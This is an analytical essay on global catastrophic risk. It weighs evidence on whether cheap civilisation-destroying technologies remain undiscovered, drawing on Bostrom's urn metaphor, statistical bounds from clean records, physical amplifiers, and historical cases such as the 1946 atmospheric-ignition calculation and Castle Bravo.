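# How Many Cheap Catastrophic Technologies Remain Undiscovered? Evidence and Its Limits

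## What is being counted: cheap technologies that could wreck civilisation

An easy catastrophic technology is one that could devastate civilisation and that a small group could make and use cheaply once somebody had worked out how. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk do not know whether any exist, how many there might be, or how hard they would be to find. Nobody is known to have found one, so all the evidence is indirect.

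Much of the discussion starts from a metaphor in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn whose contents nobody can see. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, since he sees little sign that anyone has been careful.

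Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", changes one fact of history so that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In the actual history, the physicist Leo Szilard read on 12 September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce.

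Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If he had reached President Roosevelt and the government had banned nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the physicists put out of work would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. Staff would have leaked the secret, and scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. Controlling the ingredients would have been no easier, because metal is everywhere and broken glass would have remained lying about for decades. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities burn, and the survivors give up glass and electricity and live under informers and police raids. In his pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb any more, but the knowledge remains available to whoever rebuilds.

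The story shows how much depended on a physical fact that Szilard had no way of knowing on his walk, but none of this is evidence that an easy catastrophic technology exists.

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn holds at least one black ball. He defines it more exactly as the claim that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the world today, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely, so a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to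 destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them.

The loose version could be true and the exact one false if the urn contains a black ball that no one ever draws. Bostrom assumes that someone will eventually draw it if research continues, and much depends on that assumption.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is some 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world recovered most of the loss within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what could justify drastic policing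 and global government, and a catastrophe well short of extinction seemed enough. The lower threshold also makes reassurance harder, because an argument that some mishap could not end the human species leaves open whether it could kill a billion people.

Besides easy catastrophic technologies, Bostrom's black balls include weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, activities that each do a little harm but ruinous harm in total, and experiments that go wrong. Only the "easy nukes" type involves cheap destruction by a few people, but physicists have studied experimental accidents closely, and some of their methods also apply to easy nukes.

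### Recipes for ruin and friendly worlds

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), describes "recipes for ruin": simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable recipes that could end humanity or at least do world-changing damage. This is close to an easy catastrophic technology, but the threshold for damage varies. In a later talk, *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen asks about technologies that could end humanity or kill more than about 90 per cent of people, which is six times Bostrom's death toll. Two writers who use different thresholds can disagree about whether the world is vulnerable even if they agree on every fact.

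Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis with a "friendly world hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. He chose not to define it as the negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, so neither would fit if the chance of ever reaching such capabilities were, for example, 30 per cent. By the time of *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen had dropped the true-or-false framing and instead asked how vulnerable the world is at a given time, with given technologies and institutions.

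### Number, share, timing and use

Arguments about the urn often conflate four quantities: the number of easy catastrophic technologies that are possible in principle, their share of all possible discoveries, how soon somebody would discover the first one, and how likely it is that anyone would use it.

There could be many easy catastrophic technologies even if they are a tiny share of all possible technologies. The number of ways to arrange matter grows so fast with the number of parts that, as Nielsen argues, almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long and hard people search. Thousands of easy catastrophic technologies could be among those never invented, and so do no harm.

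How soon an easy catastrophic technology is found depends on both the share of possible discoveries that are of this kind and the pace of discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that the share is one in a million and that researchers make 10,000 discoveries a year by drawing at random. The average wait for the first is then 100 years. If the pace rises tenfold, the wait drops to ten years, though the number and share of such technologies haven't changed. This is why Nielsen worries about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. In his 2025 talk he argues that it might rapidly uncover recipes that would otherwise have taken centuries to find. He adds that some of them might otherwise never have been found, so besides speeding up discovery, superintelligence could bring new parts of the urn within reach.

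Inventors don't draw from the urn at random, and Bostrom acknowledges this by adjusting the metaphor. The balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and strings might join some of them, so that pulling one out brings others with it. The urn must be long and narrow, since some inventions have to come before others, and many people are reaching in at once. With those changes, the chance that the next ball is black depends on where people are reaching and what they are looking for, not only on the share of black balls in the whole urn.

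Whether a weapon is used depends partly on how many people have access to it. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), yet nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Few actors have been able to. When many people have access to a weapon, even a rare willingness to use it matters. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation and can't be deterred. At one in a million, there would be 8,000 willing users of a weapon available to all eight billion people, but an average of only 0.01 if it were limited to 10,000 specialists, assuming specialists are as destructive as everyone else.

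The number of willing users needed to devastate civilisation depends on the damage each can do. Bostrom compares two weapons that a semi-skilled team of five could make in a year. If the weapon is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive and the world might not count as vulnerable. A biological agent that kills billions from a single release would need to succeed only once, and he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A technology might need anywhere from one willing user to thousands, and nobody knows the number in advance, so halving would prevent devastation only in a narrow range of cases.

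### What "easy" means

"Cheap" can refer to two different costs. The discovery cost is what it takes to find a technology the first time, including the failed attempts. The use cost is what it takes to make and use it once the method is known. Somebody pays the discovery cost once, perhaps a government or a university with no destructive aim, and every later user pays only the use cost.

Nuclear weapons show how far the cost of discovery can exceed the cost of use. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Nielsen cites an estimate of $4.9 million in 1996 dollars for a much later American bomb, the B83, including research and testing. That is about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. But that figure applies to a state that already has the industry to make fissile material. For a small group without that industry, the use cost remains prohibitive, even though the design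 knowledge has spread. At least two outsiders worked out plausible designs after the American weapons designer Ted Taylor remarked in a 1974 book on how simple a bomb could be, but the lack of fissile material still stops people from building them.

The most worrying combination is therefore a high discovery cost with a low use cost, because once a rich institution has paid for the discovery, everyone else faces only the use cost. The use cost can also fall after the discovery. Bostrom expects that some black balls would at first need special equipment and expertise, and that it would take several years before an average person could use them. Nielsen sees a long decline in the cost of destruction generally. He judges that by 1960 the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources, and that by 2026 bioengineering had put world-changing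 destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost.

Use cost depends on local materials as well as the laws of physics, as Nielsen illustrates with an invented planet. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand is made of magnesium grains thinly coated in inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Yet a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the grains. Burning magnesium is hot enough to free more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, so the fire would sustain itself and spread across the planet. (Nielsen made only rough checks of the chemistry.) The laws of physics are the same there as on Earth, but the sand is different, and the inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they had learned a good deal of chemistry.

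Defences matter as much as materials. Whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on the immunity people already have. Fire is a manageable danger in rich countries because they spend heavily on protection against it. Nielsen cites one estimate that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. A society can become vulnerable when somebody finds a cheap method of destruction and stop being vulnerable when protection becomes affordable, so any count of easy catastrophic technologies applies only to a particular society at a particular date.

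### What a clean record can bound

Nielsen doubts that the vulnerable world hypothesis is testable in the usual sense. Building a recipe for ruin would refute the friendly view, or come close, but no number of harmless inventions could prove it, because that view covers all possible technologies. Evidence can sometimes put an upper bound on a probability, a rate or a number, but the bound holds only under stated assumptions.

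The simplest bound comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations. If each trial independently has a probability p of disaster, the chance of n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Any higher risk would make n trials without a disaster less than 5 per cent likely, so 3/n is a 95 per cent upper limit on p. The approximation works well once n is above about 30. If 167 patients take a new drug and none has a serious reaction, the upper limit on the risk is 3/167, or 1.8 per cent.

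The limit applies to each trial, so a clean record cannot by itself rule out serious trouble over an equally long future. After ten thousand harmless inventions, the upper limit on the risk would be 3 in 10,000 per invention. At that rate, the next ten thousand would bring three disasters on average, and the chance of no disasters would be 5 per cent.

The limit is also not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reworks the drug example with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior, a statement of what one believed beforehand. It supposes that an older drug caused the reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000 and builds a prior around that figure. After 167 cases without the reaction, the expected risk was 0.022 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that it lay below 0.11 per cent, far under the simple rule's limit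 of 1.8 per cent. After only ten such cases, and with priors meant to express no opinion, the 95 per cent point ranged from almost zero to 24 per cent, depending on the prior. A prior for a new drug can usually be based on an older one, but there is no accepted prior for easy catastrophic technologies, and when the record is short the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

The rule also works only if the trials resemble the cases of concern and the record would show any disaster that had occurred. Both conditions are doubtful here. The trials cover only the conditions, substances and designs that nature or people have already tried often enough to reveal a hazard, and a new technology may fall outside that range. And if a disaster would have killed everyone able to keep the record, no surviving record can contain one. This bias is known as an observer selection effect.

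Evidence on easy catastrophic technologies comes from several fields, each of which supports a different kind of limit. Physical theory constrains the processes, such as chain reactions and self-replication, that could amplify a small input into worldwide harm, and physicists have sometimes calculated a hazard before running the experiment. Natural experiments give bounds where similar events have happened naturally many times without disaster. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, and evolution has produced vast numbers of replicators. Human survival and the absence of visible aliens are weaker evidence of the same kind. The record of invention can serve as a sample, for instance through Laplace's rule, a formula for the chance of something that has not happened yet. Past weapons programmes show what directed search, guided by a goal and by understanding,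 finds that random search does not. The economics of research bears on whether the easy discoveries have already been made, and AI research systems bear on how fast the rest might come. Experts have also estimated the risk from dangers that nobody has identified.

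## How a small input can cause worldwide harm

At 5 cents per kilowatt hour, a million dollars buys 20 million kilowatt hours of electricity. If a small group could turn all of it into one explosion, the yield would be about 17 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb and enough to wreck a city. Poison kills with far less energy, but somebody would have to get it to each of more than a billion victims. To do worldwide damage cheaply, a device must release energy already stored in its surroundings, copy itself, or upset a system that is already unstable.

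An amplifier is a process that turns a small input into a much larger effect. In his 1873 *essay on Determinism and Free Will*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system unstable if an infinitely small change now can make a finite difference within a finite time. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight and a spore that blights all the potatoes. *Physical aspects of oracles for randomness, and Hadamard's conjecture* (2014) quotes a passage in which Maxwell adds that the work needed to trigger a release of stored energy "in general bears no definite proportion to the energy developed". So conservation of energy limits how much energy a store can release, but it sets no minimum on the energy needed to trigger the release.

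Many amplifiers are chains of similar events, in which each event causes an average of R further events. If R is above one, the chain tends to grow until conditions change. At R = 2, one event leads to more than a billion in the thirtieth generation. If R is below one, the chain dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − R) events, which is 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. A small trial just below the threshold can therefore look harmless and reveal little about what happens just above it. Nielsen makes a related point that nuclear weapons depend on a qualitative transition rather than a gradual increase.

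### Nuclear and chemical chain reactions

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus usually releases two or three more neutrons. The chain reaction grows if, on average, more than one of them splits another nucleus instead of escaping or being absorbed. Each fission releases some 50 million times as much energy as burning a carbon atom. In a bomb, the heat blows the fuel apart within about a microsecond, which lets the neutrons escape and stops the reaction. The reaction doesn't spread beyond the bomb because ordinary rock, water and air can't sustain it (physicists did the calculation for air in the 1940s). The damage from one bomb therefore depends on how much fuel is inside it.

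Nielsen was surprised by how little the energy in a nuclear weapon is worth. A kiloton is about 4.2 trillion joules and a kilowatt hour is 3.6 million joules, so a kiloton equals nearly 1.2 million kilowatt hours. At 5 cents per kilowatt hour, that much electricity costs about $58,000; Nielsen's estimate is roughly $50,000. The B83 bomb costs less, at about $8,000 per kiloton, because its energy was already stored in the nuclei and its makers didn't have to supply it.

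The expensive part of a nuclear weapon is the fissile material. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) found in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that some 80 per cent of the project's money went to the plants that produced this material and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Nearly three quarters of all spending was on plant rather than operations. Wellerstein argues that German physicists were not far behind in their scientific understanding, but that Germany never came close to industrial production. Conservation of energy offers almost no protection against the discovery of a cheap way to make fissile material, because such a method would break no conservation law.

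Fire is a familiar chemical chain reaction. It spreads if burning fuel heats more than an equal amount of fresh fuel until it ignites, so a spark can burn down a forest. Damp, gaps in the fuel and a lack of oxygen stop it. The Earth as a whole doesn't burn because most of its surface has in effect burnt already. Water is hydrogen combined with oxygen, and ordinary sand is silicon combined with oxygen.

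A chemical chain reaction can cause worldwide harm even with R below one. Chlorine from CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroys ozone in a cycle that regenerates the chlorine atom. By the usual estimate, one atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it, which corresponds to an R of about 0.99999. But since the chain never grows, the damage is proportional to the amount released. A worldwide industry took decades to release enough to thin the ozone layer seriously, and a small group could not have released that much.

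### Organisms, machines, software and ideas

An epidemic grows while each case infects more than one other person. The pathogen takes its energy and materials from its hosts, so whoever releases it has to cause only the first infections, and 33 doublings would take one case to more than eight billion. Immunity stops the growth well before that. If each case would infect two people in a population with no immunity, growth ends once half the population is immune, though in the simplest model about 80 per cent of people are eventually infected. Such a disease would have to kill nearly one in five of those it infected to kill 15 per cent of the population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Immunity would limit the epidemic less if the pathogen spread more easily or escaped existing immune defences, as some biologists fear mirror bacteria might.

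In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg call a risk "cascading" if its damage grows through many moderate steps, and they give epidemics as the typical case. The many steps give people many chances to respond, and when growth is exponential, an early response can achieve far more than a late one. A long incubation period is therefore dangerous because it hides the early steps.

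Self-replicating machines would have to meet the same condition. Each machine would need to find energy and raw materials and build more than one working copy before it broke down. The gain could then be as large as for bacteria, though no known machine can do this in the open. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes two designs for controlling replication. A machine can depend on a "vitamin", a material it must get from outside, or on instructions broadcast to it. Either would make it almost impossible for the machine to replicate outside a highly artificial setting. These designs guard well against accidents, but someone who wanted a runaway machine would leave these safeguards out, so only limits on what such machines can do at all would protect against deliberate misuse.

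Copying software costs almost nothing. A computer worm spreads if each infected computer infects more than one other before somebody cleans or disconnects it, and the worm stops when it runs out of vulnerable computers. The harm depends partly on how many computers share the same flaw and partly on what equipment they control, because software can do physical damage only through equipment. In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) describe a cyberattack that shuts down health and security systems and disrupts mines and power plants, but they don't estimate how far it would spread or how many people it would kill.

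Avin and colleagues also treat ideas as replicators, including designs that people pass on to one another. "Easy nukes" would do worldwide harm in this way. Each bomb destroys only what is near it, but civilisation is in danger because many people learn the method. Its spread grows if each person who learns it teaches more than one other, though secrecy or a scarce ingredient can stop the process. A physical limit on what one device can do is therefore weak evidence about the total harm from a method that anyone can copy.

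### Power, finance, food and the climate

When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines, and when a bank fails, its creditors lose money. Such failures spread if each one causes more than one other. That number depends on the state of the network, so the same fault might cause a brief local outage one day and a regional blackout on another. Spare capacity, emergency lending and food stocks all help to stop the spread. Not every sudden collapse is a cascade. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an analysis of very fast swings in share prices driven by trading algorithms. They also cite a later analysis, which found that most of these "mini flash crashes" came mainly from a single large order.

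Damage can grow enormously in only a few steps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this "leverage", and they think it is most common where people have built systems to concentrate power or control. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since a few people in the chain of command could start a war. There are few points at which to intervene, but intervening at any one of them can be enough to prevent the harm. Nielsen credits two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, with each preventing a full-scale nuclear exchange.

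David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that interconnected systems could bring down civilisation without any single dangerous invention. In terms of the urn, an accumulation of white and grey balls would be enough. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

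Manheim starts with a simple model in which a system needs all of its N components. If component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). With 100 components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. A family farm once needed little more than the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may depend on the same satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers as many other farms.

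Independent failures seldom coincide, so a worldwide collapse requires further conditions, and Manheim gives three. People must have no simpler system to go back to. Failures must be rare enough that systems grow too complex to maintain or replace before one occurs. And the failures must either trigger one another or share a common cause. Shared causes are easy to find. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. The Spectre security flaws affected every processor that used a particular technique for running instructions ahead of time.

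We can't rely on companies to fix the problem either. The most a company can lose is its own existence, however much its failure harms others, so it spends less on resilience than would be best for society. Manheim suggests that moderate spending could make things worse, because rarer failures give people time to build more systems that depend on the one with the hidden weakness.

The examples are far too weak to establish the conclusion. One is a shortage of car paint, which is far from the scale of 1.2 billion deaths, and Manheim thinks the risk to farming is probably not yet critical. The trend could also reverse if new technologies favoured robustness, if resources became abundant or if weaknesses became easy to find. Engineers have already made computer networks fairly robust, though mainly against the faults they expected. For easy catastrophic technologies, the argument matters most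 as a warning about use cost. If food and power systems become more fragile, an existing tool that now causes only local disruption might become capable of worldwide harm without any new discovery.

A small intervention in the climate can have a large effect because it redirects sunlight. The Earth receives about 40,000 kilotons of solar energy every second, so reflecting 1 per cent of it diverts 400 kilotons a second. Fine particles high in the atmosphere can do this, but they fall out within a year or two, so keeping them there would take a long and very visible effort. Avin and colleagues' catastrophe scenarios include the opposite danger, "termination shock", in which a programme that had been offsetting a lot of warming stops and the warming returns quickly.

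The climate also amplifies changes by itself. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If each degree of warming caused a further f degrees, an initial degree would lead to 1/(1 − f) degrees in total, or two degrees at f = 0.5. Warming would grow without limit only if f reached one. Under present conditions f stays below one because a warmer planet radiates more heat into space.

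### Whether the list gives a bound

Conservation laws rule out many imagined weapons. Nielsen mentions an easy method of making antimatter as something a scientist might be tempted to look for. Earth has no significant natural store of antimatter, so the makers of an antimatter bomb would have to supply all the energy it released. Even with perfect efficiency, that would cost about $58,000 per kiloton at the electricity price above, or $58 million for a one-megaton bomb. No method could cost less without cheaper energy. The same reasoning applies to any device whose makers have to supply the energy it releases, including devices nobody has thought of.

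It doesn't apply to a store that is already full, and people have overlooked such stores before. By the early twentieth century, physicists had learned from radioactivity that atomic nuclei contain a great deal of energy, but they knew of no practical way to release it. Chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years later. Someone listing dangerous energy stores in 1930 would probably have left out uranium. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking as "an expert in explosives".

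Even after physicists understood the mechanism, they could be wrong about which materials would react. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They had thought the lithium-7 in the bomb would be inert, but Nielsen explains that it turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, much faster than expected.

Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand is an extreme case of an overlooked store of energy. Its inhabitants could know that energy is conserved and still leave fire off their list of amplifiers, and the research that revealed the danger would also show them how to start the fire. The example shows that careful people can think such a list is complete when it lacks an amplifier that could cause a catastrophe. It proves nothing about the Earth, where most of the sand has already combined with oxygen.

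Very broad headings such as "stored energy", "copying" and "instability" may cover almost everything, although climate interventions fit only if redirected sunlight counts as well. But such headings don't show how many dangerous technologies come under each. A list of specific mechanisms is more informative, though it can have gaps. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangers lie. Such a map could mark where known amplifiers might operate, but it could miss unknown ones, as a map drawn on the magnesium planet would have missed fire. Avin and colleagues concede that even searching every combination in their classification would be no guarantee against "black swans".

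So the list of amplifiers can't be used to set an upper limit on the number of easy catastrophic technologies. It is more useful for judging a particular proposal, because once somebody has named a mechanism, physicists can sometimes calculate, before anyone tries the experiment, whether the chain would grow.

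## Hazards calculated before the experiment

In the summer of 1942, at a secret meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse. The energy they released might then heat the next layer of air until its nitrogen fused too. Nobody could safely test this by experiment, because the only full test was to set off a bomb.

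Hans Bethe, later head of the theory division at Los Alamos, thought a chain reaction very unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, was worried enough to take a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer wanted further experiments. Bethe's estimates suggested that the first bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed. But when it exploded in the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

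In a popular version of the story, Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. That figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, wonders how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's memoir almost word for word. Bethe denied there had ever been such a threshold, saying that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

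### The 1946 calculation

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. A fusion reaction could spread only if newly heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy by radiation, so they calculated both rates.

In estimating the energy gains, they assumed the worst wherever they lacked data. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided hard enough to touch, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most its fragments could carry away. They did the calculation twice, once allowing for the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart and once ignoring it.

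The fragments would share their energy with other nuclei and, more slowly, with electrons. The electrons would give off their share as X-rays, which would escape because air is so transparent to them. According to Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, wartime accelerator experiments at the University of Notre Dame supported Compton's estimates of these energy losses, but the estimate of the gains was purely theoretical.

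Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". It was always above one, but it shrank as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or some 116 billion degrees. Even there, fusion would replace only about 63 per cent of the energy the air radiated, and the reaction would die out. Nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million degrees, which is tens of thousands of times cooler, and at such temperatures nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse.

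The size of the hot region gave a further margin of safety. Fragments would escape from a small pocket of hot air before they could heat it, so the three physicists considered a sphere 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the energy released by fissioning about 1,500 tonnes of material. A 20-kiloton bomb fissions roughly one kilogram, and they expected at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy to be available for heating the air in this way. In a larger region, the X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy, which ought to stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

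In "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less categorical than Bethe. They left open a "distant possibility" that a more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

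Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds made the missing measurement in the early 1950s, before the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb. They built a machine to accelerate nitrogen nuclei at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, and found that fusion was too rare to make igniting the atmosphere a credible threat. It was rarer than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, as Wiescher and Langanke note, so the safety margin was wider than calculated. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains and an explosion of about 20 million megatons, compared with 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

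Theory could give a limit here without a natural test because an upper limit on the fusion rate was enough, and that could be derived from the size of the nuclei.

### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 had more than twice its predicted yield. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that about 665 people on nearby islands received excessive doses of radiation. The task force had to evacuate three atolls, and a crew member on a Japanese fishing boat died.

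The lithium-7 explanation that Nielsen gives is false, according to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, by Bates and Chadwick (2024) of Los Alamos. The explanation also appears in popular histories and internal Los Alamos documents. The designers did know little about the reaction. A paper published on the day of the test put the rate of one route to tritium at about a seventh of the modern figure for the whole reaction, though by July the laboratory had a nearly correct estimate. But when Bates and Chadwick's colleagues simulated the explosion with modern software, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Livermore got similar results with its own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect another weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described matter under extreme conditions, but concede that the real reason "may never be fully understood".

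I trust two modern simulations more than a story that people mostly repeated from one another, but the simulations are still calculations about an event nobody can rerun.

Either way, experienced physicists who knew the stakes were high got a central prediction wrong by a factor of more than two, and for decades most people who wrote about the error probably gave the wrong reason for it.

An error that large in the ignition calculation would have eliminated the 1.6 margin at 10 MeV, but not the much larger margin at the temperatures that bombs produce. Bravo's designers also wanted the most accurate forecast possible, which could err in either direction, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger.

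### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability of disaster assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter when the probability is tiny. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose physicists calculate that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Suppose also that the chance of a flaw in their argument is one in a thousand, and that disaster would still be unlikely given a flaw, again one in a thousand. The total is

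(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. The possible flaw accounts for 99.9 per cent of it. If the physicists had called the disaster impossible, as Bethe did, the total would still be one in a million.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which found that journals had retracted about 6 per 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors also never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding or copying mistakes. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

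Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and physicists may be more careful when the world is at stake. Many rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion. But in the worked example, the chance of a serious flaw would have to fall to one in a million to matter as little as the calculated risk, and nothing in the evidence suggests that scientific arguments are that reliable. Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. One collider safety analysis took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one.

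Ord and colleagues assess the theory, the model and the calculations separately, because checking the calculations can't reveal every error. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, which such a check could have revealed. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years without accounting for radioactive heating, which was then unknown, and checking his calculations would not have revealed the omission. Ord and colleagues use Bravo as their example of a faulty model and attribute the error to lithium-7. That explanation seems to be wrong, but their formula doesn't depend on it.

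When the calculated risk is one in a billion, a flaw in the calculation probably means that the real risk is higher, because almost any other figure is higher. For moderate probabilities, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower. This argument might seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

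The chance of disaster given a flaw is harder to estimate, because there is usually little evidence about it. In the example, a chance of one in ten would make the total risk about one in 10,000, while a chance of one in a million would make it two in a billion. The formula shows that a figure of one in a billion can be far too low, but it gives a better figure only if the other inputs can be justified.

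A second, independent argument greatly reduces the estimated risk. If it also rules out the disaster and has its own one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both arguments will fail only one time in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk drops to about two in a billion. The reduction is smaller if the arguments share assumptions. If the second would fail in a tenth of the cases in which the first does, the total risk is about one in ten million. The later work on ignition was only partly independent. Zucker and Reynolds replaced a guess with a measurement, but that measurement still had to go into a comparison of gains and losses.

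### Named and unnamed mechanisms

Calculation can put a strong limit on the danger from an identified mechanism, especially if pessimistic assumptions still leave a wide margin and independent checks agree. Such a limit can apply to deliberate attempts as well as accidents. For example, if air always loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, nobody can ignite the atmosphere, even on purpose.

But the limit applies only to the materials and conditions in the calculation, and a determined searcher can change those. Teller wanted a fusion weapon, and the methods he used to assess nitrogen also helped him look for better fuels. Deuterium nuclei repel each other much less than nitrogen nuclei, so they fuse at lower temperatures. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1952.

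Small remaining risks also add up. If physicists examined a thousand proposed mechanisms and each still had a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster, the combined chance could be as high as one in a thousand.

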